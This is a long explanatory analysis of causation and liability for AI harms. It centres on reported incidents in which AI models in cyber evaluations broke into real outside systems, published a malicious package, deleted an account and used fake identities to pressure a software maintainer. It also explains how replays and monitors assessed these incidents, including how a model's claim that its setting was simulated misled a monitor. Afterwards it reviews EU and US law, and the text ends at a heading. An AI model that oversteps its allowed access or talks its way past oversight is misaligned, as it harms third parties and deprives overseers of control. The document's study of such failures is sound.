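OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and reported three incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, in a batch of transcripts that the search had missed. (A transcript is the full record of a model's reasoning, its actions and the responses it received.)

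| Model | Why it went after a real system | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6, in January | It had accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
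| Mythos 5 | It planned to reach the target through software that the target's staff would install | Published a malicious package in a public software registry, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognized a real company and stopped |

Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package in the hour before the registry removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware.

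Six of the runs in the first search, about one in 23,500, led to a break-in, so P, the probability of harm in Hand's formula, was small for any single run. But checking a network once would have protected every run on it, so the burden per run was close to zero, and skipping the check is hard to defend. The two companies could still argue over which of them should have checked, since Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between them.

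### Anthropic's July diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and alignment is the extent to which a model acts as its developer intends. Anthropic said the models mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise because it had told them they were offline. The company also noted that its newest model had stopped after recognizing a real target. It thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet altogether if the prompt had made clear which systems were in scope.

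The evidence for this account was mostly the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The account implies a but-for claim that Anthropic had not yet tested, that the models would have stopped if they had known the systems were real.

By August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic was describing two alignment problems as well as the operational one. In a much longer assessment published on September 9, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Much of the new evidence came from a technique called replay, or resampling.

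### How replay works

A replay has five steps.

1. Choose a point in the transcript, usually just before a harmful action, and delete everything after it.
2. Leave the remaining record unchanged for one set of replays. For another set, change one thing, for instance by adding a sentence to the last message.
3. Let the model continue from that point many times. The continuations differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
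4. Use a second AI model to make up the responses of the websites and computers it contacts, so that nothing reaches the real internet.
5. Use an automated grader, also an AI model, to judge whether each continuation contains the harmful action, and compare the rates.

The second step almost literally applies Robertson's rule of correcting the conduct and changing nothing else. Volvo did much the same for its braking at Tempe, but nobody could rerun Rafaela Vasquez's decisions. With a language model, an experimenter can measure how the decision-maker would have reacted, which is usually guesswork.

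If the model stops after a warning in 40 of 100 replays, we still do not know whether it would have stopped in the original run. A court would have to use that rate to make a finding about that run.

### What changed the diagnosis

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize a real system. It showed fresh copies of the model each response from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies rated 79 percent of the responses as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for only 1 percent. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, 66 percent against 31 percent, during the period when it debated whether its surroundings were real.

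Anthropic then tested the but-for claim. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, while the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 percent. This is the strongest evidence against the July account, because the added signs changed what the model wrote about its situation but hardly affected its actions.

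Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet kept Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. In 22 percent of the replays that included this statement, the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The rate at which it acknowledged this peaked at about 88 percent shortly after it committed to its plan. By action 250, the rate had fallen to about 15 percent, even though evidence that the internet was real had accumulated. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

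Anthropic concluded that the models showed biased reasoning, meaning they read the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning they pursued a task even when doing so could cause harm. Opus 4.7 mainly showed recklessness, since it wrote that the company it was attacking was real and assumed it had permission. In its replays, more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access did.

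Replays also weakened the July report's most reassuring example, in which the internal research model recognized a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays, so the original run was apparently lucky. Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity and found hints of doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down, but called this evidence inconclusive.

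The operational failure and the alignment failure are both but-for causes. A sealed network would have prevented the break-ins, and so would a model that acted on the warning signs. Anthropic still calls the configuration error the "proximate cause", meaning the event that triggered the break-ins, not the legal limit on liability. The change of diagnosis matters for liability because Irregular shared responsibility for the network, but only Anthropic trained the models.

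### What each precaution would have done

Anthropic reported evidence on six precautions, mostly from the three incidents it studied in depth.

| Precaution | Finding |
|---|---|
| Isolating the network as intended | Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened |
| Switching on the filters from its public products | They would have stopped all three runs almost immediately |
| Blocking actions automatically | A monitor built in August reliably caught the behavior. An existing one, from Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and 7 percent of the internal model's |
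| Reviewing transcripts afterwards with offline monitors | They flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack and about 1 percent of Mythos 5's. They caught the internal model, but probably only because it had written about the harm |
| Stating the scope of the task | A reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays if it came immediately before the model's next step, and in 40 percent if it came three steps earlier |
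| Letting the model abandon the task | The internal model gave up in every replay from the point where its target disappeared, and in 40 percent from a later point |

The isolation failure is the simplest to explain. The Claude models used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's model broke out of a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. Under Robertson's method, the correction is a proper check of the isolation before testing. Mythos 5 reached the internet by its thirtieth action, so a tester looking for an open connection would probably have found one.

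The causal argument about the product filters is equally strong, but the argument that leaving them off was a breach is weak. The filters reacted to the instructions themselves, which told the model to hack something, so turning them on would have stopped the test. Similarly, a rule that only swimmers may work on barges would have saved Grimstad, but the argument that lacking such a rule was a breach is weak.

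The share of actions that an automatic monitor blocks can be a misleading measure of how well it prevents harm. The internal model's attacks on its neighbors lasted about 250 actions. If the monitor had blocked 7 percent of them at even intervals, the first block would have come after about 14 actions, and in replays the model rarely resumed an attack after a block. But the blocks may have been bunched together or missed the actions that mattered, and Anthropic concluded that this monitor might not have reliably prevented harm. Mythos 5 was blocked far more often but kept trying similar actions. The coding product asks a human for approval after three blocks in a row, which would probably have ended the attempt.

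The August monitor did best, but Anthropic built it knowing what it had to catch. That hindsight weakens its success as evidence of breach, just as it weakens Uber's test of its repaired software.

An offline monitor reads a transcript after the run, so it can prevent later incidents but not the one it detects. The early Opus 4.6 run in January got out through the same kind of opening that the internal research model found months later. If someone had reviewed the January transcript promptly and closed the opening, the later incident would probably not have happened, and a wider check might have prevented the other two. Anthropic had been reviewing only a sample of such transcripts.

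Mythos 5's transcript showed a weakness in these monitors. The model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor, which read that reasoning, accepted the description. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and responses, the share of actions it flagged rose from 1 percent to about 50 percent.

The strongest evidence that a model would have used a way to give up comes from the incident Anthropic studied least. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task as soon as its target became unreachable, and seven more times later in the run, but a fault in the test software made the command useless. Investigators don't need to re-run the model to learn whether it would have given up, because it tried to do so before it attacked anyone.

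Anthropic also said it had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocks its way and one without them. The second version did slightly worse in safety tests at the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing those tasks a mistake.

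This decision would appeal to a plaintiff because the alternative existed and the company had compared the two, but the evidence that the decision caused the incident is weaker. In simulated scenarios, a model trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic did not report replaying the incident with either alternative model.

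### The probability that a missing safeguard was necessary

Suppose that harm follows with probability p₀ when a safeguard is missing and p₁ when it is present. If the safeguard never causes harm itself, the probability that its absence was necessary for a harm that did occur is

(p₀ − p₁) / p₀.

This is the recall formula, 1 − r₁/r₀, with probabilities in place of crash rates. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl (2000) call the result the probability of necessity in *Probabilities of Causation* and give the conditions under which the formula holds.

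The runs with and without the safeguard must otherwise be comparable. Tesla's fleet data could not guarantee that, because owners with and without an update may drive differently. Replay comes much closer to ensuring this, because the experimenter starts every run from the same record and decides which ones get the safeguard.

The other condition is that the safeguard never causes harm. If it sometimes does, the formula gives only a minimum. Suppose p₀ is 50 percent and p₁ is 40 percent, so the formula gives 20 percent. The safeguard might have prevented harm in 10 runs out of 100 and caused none. Or it might have prevented harm in all 50 harmful runs and caused it in 40 others, in which case its absence was necessary for the harm every time. The evidence fits both, so the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. Doubts about whether a safeguard might backfire therefore help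 a defendant on breach but not on causation.

Anthropic's scope reminder told Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The researchers inserted it at different numbers of turns before the point where the model was about to act (one turn is one step of reasoning and action). Without a reminder, the model did not stop in any replay, so p₀ is 100 percent.

| Turns since the reminder | Replays that stop | p₁ | Probability of necessity | More likely than not? |
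|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 90% | Yes |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55% | Yes |
| 2 | 45% | 55% | 45% | No |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 40% | No |

Because p₀ is 100 percent, the probability of necessity equals the share that stop, and the reminder cannot cause harm that would not have happened without it. On these figures, a company that sued Anthropic for omitting a reminder would win if the reminder belonged one turn back and lose if it belonged two turns back.

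The line between winning and losing is less firm than the table suggests. The percentages are all multiples of five, which is consistent with 20 replays per condition. If so, 55 and 45 percent are 11 and 9 replays, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Nobody would have placed the reminder one or two turns before the attack, because they wouldn't have known when it was coming. The realistic precaution is a statement of scope in the original prompt, but Mythos 5 committed to its plan about 67 actions into the run. Extending the trend in the table suggests that a statement that early would have had less than 40 percent of the effect needed. But a model that had the instruction from the beginning might never have started down that path, as Anthropic supposed in July. Replays from action 67 start too late to test this, so it would take a new set of complete runs, half of them with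 a scope statement in the prompt.

If a tester had relied on the internal model's own judgment as a safeguard, the chance of the model continuing over the next ten actions would have fallen only from 100 percent to 94.5 percent. The probability of necessity is therefore 5.5 percent, and a victim who blamed the safeguard's failure would easily lose. The model recognized the company's name just before it stopped. When Anthropic replaced the name with an invented one, the model did not stop in any replay, so the real name was necessary every time it did stop, since (5.5 − 0) / 5.5 = 1. The real name was far from sufficient, because the model continued 94.5 percent of the time even when it was present.

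Anthropic also raised the possibility that a model with a small chance of stopping at each point would eventually stop. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would be more likely than not to have stopped after 13 such stretches, or 130 actions. If the chances were correlated, because a model that has explained away one warning tends to explain away the next, it might never stop. Anthropic did not know which case was closer to the truth.

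### How omitting a useful safeguard can cost nothing

The one-half threshold causes a problem when a safeguard helps but does not usually succeed. Suppose a developer's systems injure 100 people, each of whom loses $1 million, and a $5 million safeguard would have prevented 40 of the injuries. The developer was careless under Hand's formula because it could have avoided $40 million of harm for $5 million. But each victim can show only a 40 percent chance that the safeguard would have prevented their injury. If nothing else distinguishes the victims, all 100 lose their cases, and the developer pays no damages and has saved the cost of the safeguard.

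Under this rule, the developer wins every case, however many people it injures, as long as the safeguard it left out works less than half the time. A company with good replay tools could measure how often each candidate safeguard works and see which ones it can omit without ever being liable. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so. The rule errs in the other direction too, since a developer that omits a safeguard with a 60 percent success rate has to pay all 100 victims, including the 40 whom the safeguard would not have helped.

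Plaintiffs can partly overcome this problem by naming more than one omission. If the developer carelessly omitted two safeguards, each of which would have worked 40 percent of the time independently of the other, the two together would have prevented 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64 percent, of the injuries. A victim who names both omissions therefore passes the 50 percent threshold, which is another reason to choose the untaken precaution carefully. The tactic is harder to use when two companies, such as a developer and its testing partner, each omitted one safeguard, because each can argue that correcting its own conduct would probably have changed nothing. Ordinary but-for causation does not cover that situation, but the Canadian exception for several wrongdoers might.

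In medical cases, some courts use a more general answer called loss of chance. They treat the lost chance itself as the injury and award a matching share of the damages. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor had failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5 percent chance of survival when the negligence occurred, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld an award of 37.5 percent of the full damages for his death. Under this rule, each of the 100 victims in the example above would receive $400,000. The developer would pay $40 million, exactly the harm it caused, so it would have had good reason to spend the $5 million.

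Other courts refuse to award damages for a lost chance. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital missed a boy's hip injury from a fall, and prompt treatment would have given him a 25 percent chance of avoiding permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the full damages, but the House of Lords reversed because, on the balance of probabilities, the fall had already made the disability unavoidable. The main objection to damages for a lost chance is that they compensate people whom the defendant probably did not harm. They could also make almost any careless act grounds for a claim, since almost any precaution has some chance of helping. And courts that award partial damages when the chance was below one half usually still award full damages when it was above.

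The Massachusetts court limited its ruling to medical malpractice, partly because medicine has reliable survival statistics. Replay might supply comparable statistics for AI systems, which is an argument for extending the doctrine. But the defendant usually runs the replays. A doctor doesn't control the cancer registry, whereas a developer chooses where each replay starts, what it changes and what counts as stopping. Any of these choices can move a figure from 55 percent to 45 percent.

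### How far to trust a replay

The starting point of a replay matters most, because a replay that begins at action 67 includes everything the model did and wrote before then. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity makes it more likely to carry on, and calls this a momentum effect. If so, a replay that starts late will understate what a safeguard would have achieved had it been there from the start.

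The baseline also differs between experiments. In the reminder experiment, no replay stopped without a reminder. In another experiment, which sampled one turn at the moment Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 23 percent of unmodified replays did not proceed. The two experiments measured different things, so their results can't simply be combined. But if the right baseline for the reminder were 77 percent, a reminder one turn back would have a probability of necessity of (77 − 45) / 77, or 42 percent, and a plaintiff who would win with a 100 percent baseline would lose.

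A replay also stops well before the harm occurs. After committing to its plan, Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions before it published the package, and it spent most of them failing to open an account. The replays measured whether the model would keep trying, which is good evidence of what it was disposed to do but doesn't reliably show whether the security company would have escaped harm.

Another model generates the responses in a replay, so the replayed model may detect that the setting is artificial. Its excuse that the internet is simulated is also true in a replay. Both problems weaken the evidence that a model would act the same way in the real world. They matter less when comparing two sets of replays, as long as the change being tested does not make the setting look more or less artificial.

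Automated graders make mistakes, and Anthropic's staff could not check all of their judgments, so the company trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates. If a grader misses a fifth of the harmful actions in both sets, for example, p₀ and p₁ in the formula shrink by the same proportion and their ratio stays the same. But false alarms increase p₁ proportionally more than p₀, which makes the safeguard look less useful than it was.

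A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely than it would in reality, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of simulated runs (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). Later Claude models raised it much more often, so their better results may reflect better detection of tests. This is a serious problem for the argument that a newer model would have prevented the incident.

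The same argument can give different results depending on who builds the simulation. In Anthropic's version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs and Opus 5, a newer model, did so in 31 percent. In AISI's version, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and Opus 5 did so in 1 percent. Anthropic's definition of harm is broader. If using Opus 5 were the untaken precaution, the probability of necessity would be 62 percent on Anthropic's figures and 98 percent on AISI's.

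Finally, Anthropic was investigating itself. It held the transcripts and the models, and no victim could have run these experiments. But its second diagnosis was worse for its reputation than its first, it published the Mythos 5 transcript, and it disclosed that it had shipped the less cautious version of the model. These are reasons to trust its good faith, though they don't show that it asked every question a plaintiff's expert would have asked.

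### The UK institute's incident

AISI had its own incident in the last week of July 2026, with some of the same models. It was running a capture-the-flag challenge on seven models when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

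In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and it found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the developers' filters. In the Claude tests Anthropic ran, the open connection was unintended and had no benefit to weigh against its risk. AISI's connection did have a benefit, so it is easier to defend in Hand's terms as a reasonable trade-off. But because AISI knew the models were online, its decision is also easier to criticize on foreseeability. The institute said it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did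 not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

The untaken precaution is different too. Because the test needed some network access, correcting AISI's conduct just far enough means limiting what the models could reach and watching them as they worked, rather than sealing the network. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it is hard to call them impractical. It is less certain that they would have worked than that a sealed network would have, since a model allowed to download tools from a website might also find a way to post to it. Live monitoring would have had a good chance of making a difference, because the conduct went on from July 25 to July 28, and general security monitoring, which was not designed for this purpose, stopped it within an hour of detecting it.

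AISI named two other contributing factors, though its own evidence limits how much each one explains. The first was a mistake in the prompt, which in some runs led the model to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. In other runs, the model went outside the rules even though it had everything it needed. The second was that AISI had never told the models to stay off outside systems.

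Järviniemi and colleagues tested what such an instruction would have done. Long-running systems write summaries of their earlier work when the full record grows too long. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still attacked in every replay, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

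The formula gives that heading a probability of necessity of 88 percent. With only 25 replays, the plausible range runs from about 69 to 97 percent, all of it above one half. The model could continue for up to 50 turns after reading the summary, so the instruction held up far better than Anthropic's reminder did after three. The wording was blunter and the supporting evidence stronger, which may explain the difference. The result also suggests that the 40 percent figure is too pessimistic an estimate for a clear prohibition at the start of a task. It favors Anthropic and AISI less than it might seem, because a careful tester in July had no particular reason to write "do not attack this maintainer", and a general statement of scope is a weaker instruction.

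Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that a challenge is solvable, to monitor runs live, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that might be false. According to Anthropic, open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI (2026) wrote in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That is sound engineering, and it makes the causal question easier because a sealed network works the same way on every model, so nobody has to estimate how a particular model would have reacted.

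### Independent review

AISI also has a conflict of interest, because it ran the test. Its October analysis covers the model's failings; AISI had covered its own failings separately. AISI and Anthropic agree on the main findings about Mythos 5. That agreement is some evidence for the findings because the two have different incentives, but they also shared transcripts and discussed results as they worked.

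METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, is supposed to provide the outside check. Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR access, for an initial eight weeks, to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of December 5, 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents.

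METR did publish a review of a different Anthropic document in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and had done neither. They expected different terms in future. For the incidents, the most important term is whether METR can run its own replays, because a reviewer who can only read Anthropic's results has to accept Anthropic's choice of where each replay started. In July, Anthropic said the planned review would include access to the relevant models for that kind of sampling.

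## Laws that presume or define causation

Anthropic could replay Mythos 5's decisions because it had the transcripts and the model. Victims usually have neither, and a plaintiff with no evidence of what a safeguard would have done normally loses, as Grimstad's widow did. Legislators can change that by specifying what courts should presume when evidence is missing. They can also define which harms count as caused by an AI model.

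The European Union has the most developed set of presumptions. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, sets out what product liability law in every member state must contain. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service "after 8 December 2026". A 1985 directive still governs older products. Courts will have to decide which directive covers a chatbot that launched in 2023 and got a new model in 2027.

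The Directive treats software as a product, which settles a question in Europe that the Garcia ruling left open in the United States. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect" or falls short of legal safety requirements. The injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. The companies whose systems Claude entered during Anthropic's tests would have to rely on other law, such as national negligence rules.

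### What the defendant has to disclose

Under Article 9, a claimant must first present "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". The court then orders the company to hand over "relevant evidence that is at the defendant's disposal", as far as necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets and make the company present its material in a form an outsider can understand. The company can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as chats saved on a phone.

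American plaintiffs already get much of this through pretrial discovery, but many European courts seldom order one side to disclose its files to the other. Article 9 could cover the kinds of records at issue in the American cases, such as safety test results, automated flags or the shooter's chats that OpenAI wanted to keep sealed after Tumbler Ridge.

The duty covers only what is "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never made a record, or deleted it long ago, has no record to disclose.

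### The presumptions in Article 10

A claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Article 10 lists situations in which the court must presume one or more of these.

| Provision | What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(a) | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| 10(2)(b) | The product breaks "mandatory product safety requirements" meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
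| 10(2)(c) | "An obvious malfunction" in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question" | Causal link |
| 10(4) | Even after disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is "likely" | Defect, causal link or both |

A company that hides its test results therefore faces only a presumption of defect. The claimant still has to establish that the defect caused the injury, usually through Article 10(3). The Directive does not specify whether a presumed defect is enough to invoke that article. If it is, a refusal to disclose could leave the claimant with little else to prove.

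Under Article 10(3), a court presumes causation if the defect typically causes that type of accident, so the claimant doesn't have to prove what would have happened in the particular case without the defect. Suppose a court held that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads outside its design. A distracted driver hitting a parked car on such a road looks like a typical result. The court would then presume that the defect caused the crash, and Tesla would have to show that McGee would have hit the Tahoe anyway. The typical result of a chatbot discussing suicide methods is much less clear, since courts have decided no such cases.

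Damage can be typical of a defect even when the defect probably did not cause it. In the hypothetical recall example, stricter driver checks would have prevented only 20 percent of the crashes. A victim with no other evidence would lose in an American court, but might win under Article 10(3) if judges accept that such crashes are typical of weak checks.

Article 10(4) depends on the word "likely", which the Directive does not define. If "likely" means a probability above one half, the presumption adds little in countries where that is already the standard of proof. It adds more in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true. If "likely" means a lower probability, the presumption changes results everywhere. The Directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of technology complex enough to make proof difficult, and a claimant does not have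 to explain how the system works internally.

Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes two earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that moved in this direction. In 2015, the court allowed national judges to treat a heart device as defective because it belonged to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, without proof that the individual device was faulty. In 2017, it let judges infer from serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness, even though there was no scientific consensus, but it barred national rules that made the inference automatic. The new Directive makes the presumption mandatory once its conditions are met, but the company can still disprove it.

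### Rebuttal and the state-of-the-art defence

A company rebuts the presumption of causation by answering the but-for question that the claimant would otherwise have had to answer. It might show that the injury happened before the faulty update arrived, or that the victim had already decided on the same course of action.

Article 11 also gives companies several complete defences. The most contested one excuses a maker who proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This brings back a narrower form of the foreseeability that strict liability otherwise leaves out. The standard is what anyone could have discovered, so a company is not excused if it missed the defect because it ran too few tests. The defence also differs from Florida's state-of-the-art statute, which led to arguments about which safety features other carmakers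 offered in 2019. A European maker that knew of the danger could not use this defence merely because its competitors' products were equally dangerous.

For AI systems, the relevant period extends past the release date. Under the defence, knowledge that emerges while the product remains within the maker's control also counts, and a maker that can send out updates keeps that control. Makers are also liable for a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety". However, a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better version came later. The American rules on later safety measures address a similar concern.

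Member states can remove the state-of-the-art defence. Those that already excluded it had until December 9, 2026 to notify the Commission that they would keep doing so. New exceptions must cover specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate.

Article 13 would have changed the Benavides result much more than any presumption. Under it, a third party's conduct does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, so Tesla would have been liable for the full $129 million in compensation instead of its 33 percent share, and could then have sought a contribution from McGee. The injured person's own fault can still reduce an award, so a chatbot company could point to how a user behaved, but Article 15 would prevent it from using its terms of use to exclude liability.

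### The AI Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive does not cover claims based on carelessness, such as one against a hospital that misused an AI system. The European Commission proposed a second directive for these claims in 2022. In the copy published by the Council of the European Union, the proposed presumption of causation had three conditions.

1. The defendant broke a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".
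2. It was "reasonably likely" that this fault influenced what the AI system produced or failed to produce.
3. The claimant proved that the output, or its absence, led to the damage.

The court would then have presumed the link between the fault and the output. The proposal's example was damage that occurred while a system was being used outside its permitted area of operation, which closely resembles the use of Autopilot on Card Sound Road. Failing to file paperwork with a regulator would not have triggered the presumption, because it could hardly have affected the output.

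The presumption covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. If the Raines had sued under such a law, it might have helped them show that a relaxed safety rule led to ChatGPT's replies, but not that the replies led to Adam's death. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not have applied where the claimant could get enough evidence from the logs and documents that the AI Act requires.

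The proposal did more about missing records than the Product Liability Directive does. According to the text on EU Monitor, courts could have ordered a defendant "to disclose or to preserve evidence" and would have presumed a breach of duty if the defendant disobeyed. But the rule covered only evidence the defendant had at its disposal when the court gave the order.

The European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive on October 6, 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the Commission thought governments were unlikely to agree on it. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of that year, had wanted to keep working on the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

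### Incident reports under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses causation to define serious incidents. Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. The word "indirectly" includes harms that result from a person's decision, such as when a nurse delays treatment because software ranked a patient as low priority.

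Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report these incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the starting date as August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the other requirements for high-risk systems, in many cases to December 2027. Such a delay would mean the reporting duty covers fewer systems in the meantime.

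Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for a major disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health. For a death, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough, so the developer must report even if nobody has shown that the person would have lived without the model. A low threshold makes sense here because an unnecessary report does much less harm than a mistaken judgment of liability, and the authority needs the information while it can still act.

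### Causation in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

American states have so far concentrated on defining causation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model "will materially contribute to" serious harm, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

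"Materially contribute" is a looser standard than the but-for test. On an ordinary reading, a model could materially contribute to an attack that would have happened without it, just as two fires can each contribute to burning down a house that either would have destroyed alone.

One exclusion covers information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". A regulator applying it does not have to ask whether the attacker would have found the information, whereas a court hearing the "available elsewhere" argument does. The information must also be available from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. Without that condition, two developers whose chatbots gave the same dangerous instructions could each cite the other's chatbot to claim the exclusion. Because the public version must be in a similar form, a working plan that a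 model assembled from scattered facts would probably fall outside the exclusion unless the plan itself was public.

SB 53 also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The second exclusion adds little to the main definition, except to make clear that a developer is not responsible for a whole hacking tool merely because the tool includes its model.

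None of the incidents discussed appears to meet this definition of catastrophic risk. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and wounded 27, which is below the threshold, and ChatGPT did none of the acts the definition lists. Claude's break-ins were cyberattacks but caused far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also requires reports when loss of control over a model causes death or injury, or when a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The published facts of the break-ins do not seem to fit either description.

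The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original version of New York's RAISE Act, covered harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", such as a terrorist who used a model. It attributed that harm to the developer only if three conditions held.

- The developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm".
- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
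- "Alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols" could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

In a single sentence, the legislature had combined a test of factual cause, a limit like proximate cause and a requirement to name a precaution that was not taken. The third condition would have helped developers by requiring a regulator to identify a safeguard that could have worked.

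The rule never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on March 27, 2026, which applies from January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. The final text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and adopts SB 53's definition and exclusions almost word for word. Whether a developer is responsible for a criminal's use of its model now depends on the phrase "materially contribute", with no reference to alternative designs. The legislature also dropped a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

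Victims cannot sue under the RAISE Act, and developers can still argue that "another person, entity, or factor, may be responsible". The Act does not change existing rights, so victims can still bring ordinary negligence or product claims. These definitions will mainly determine what companies must assess and report.

### AB 316 and the federal AI LEAD Act

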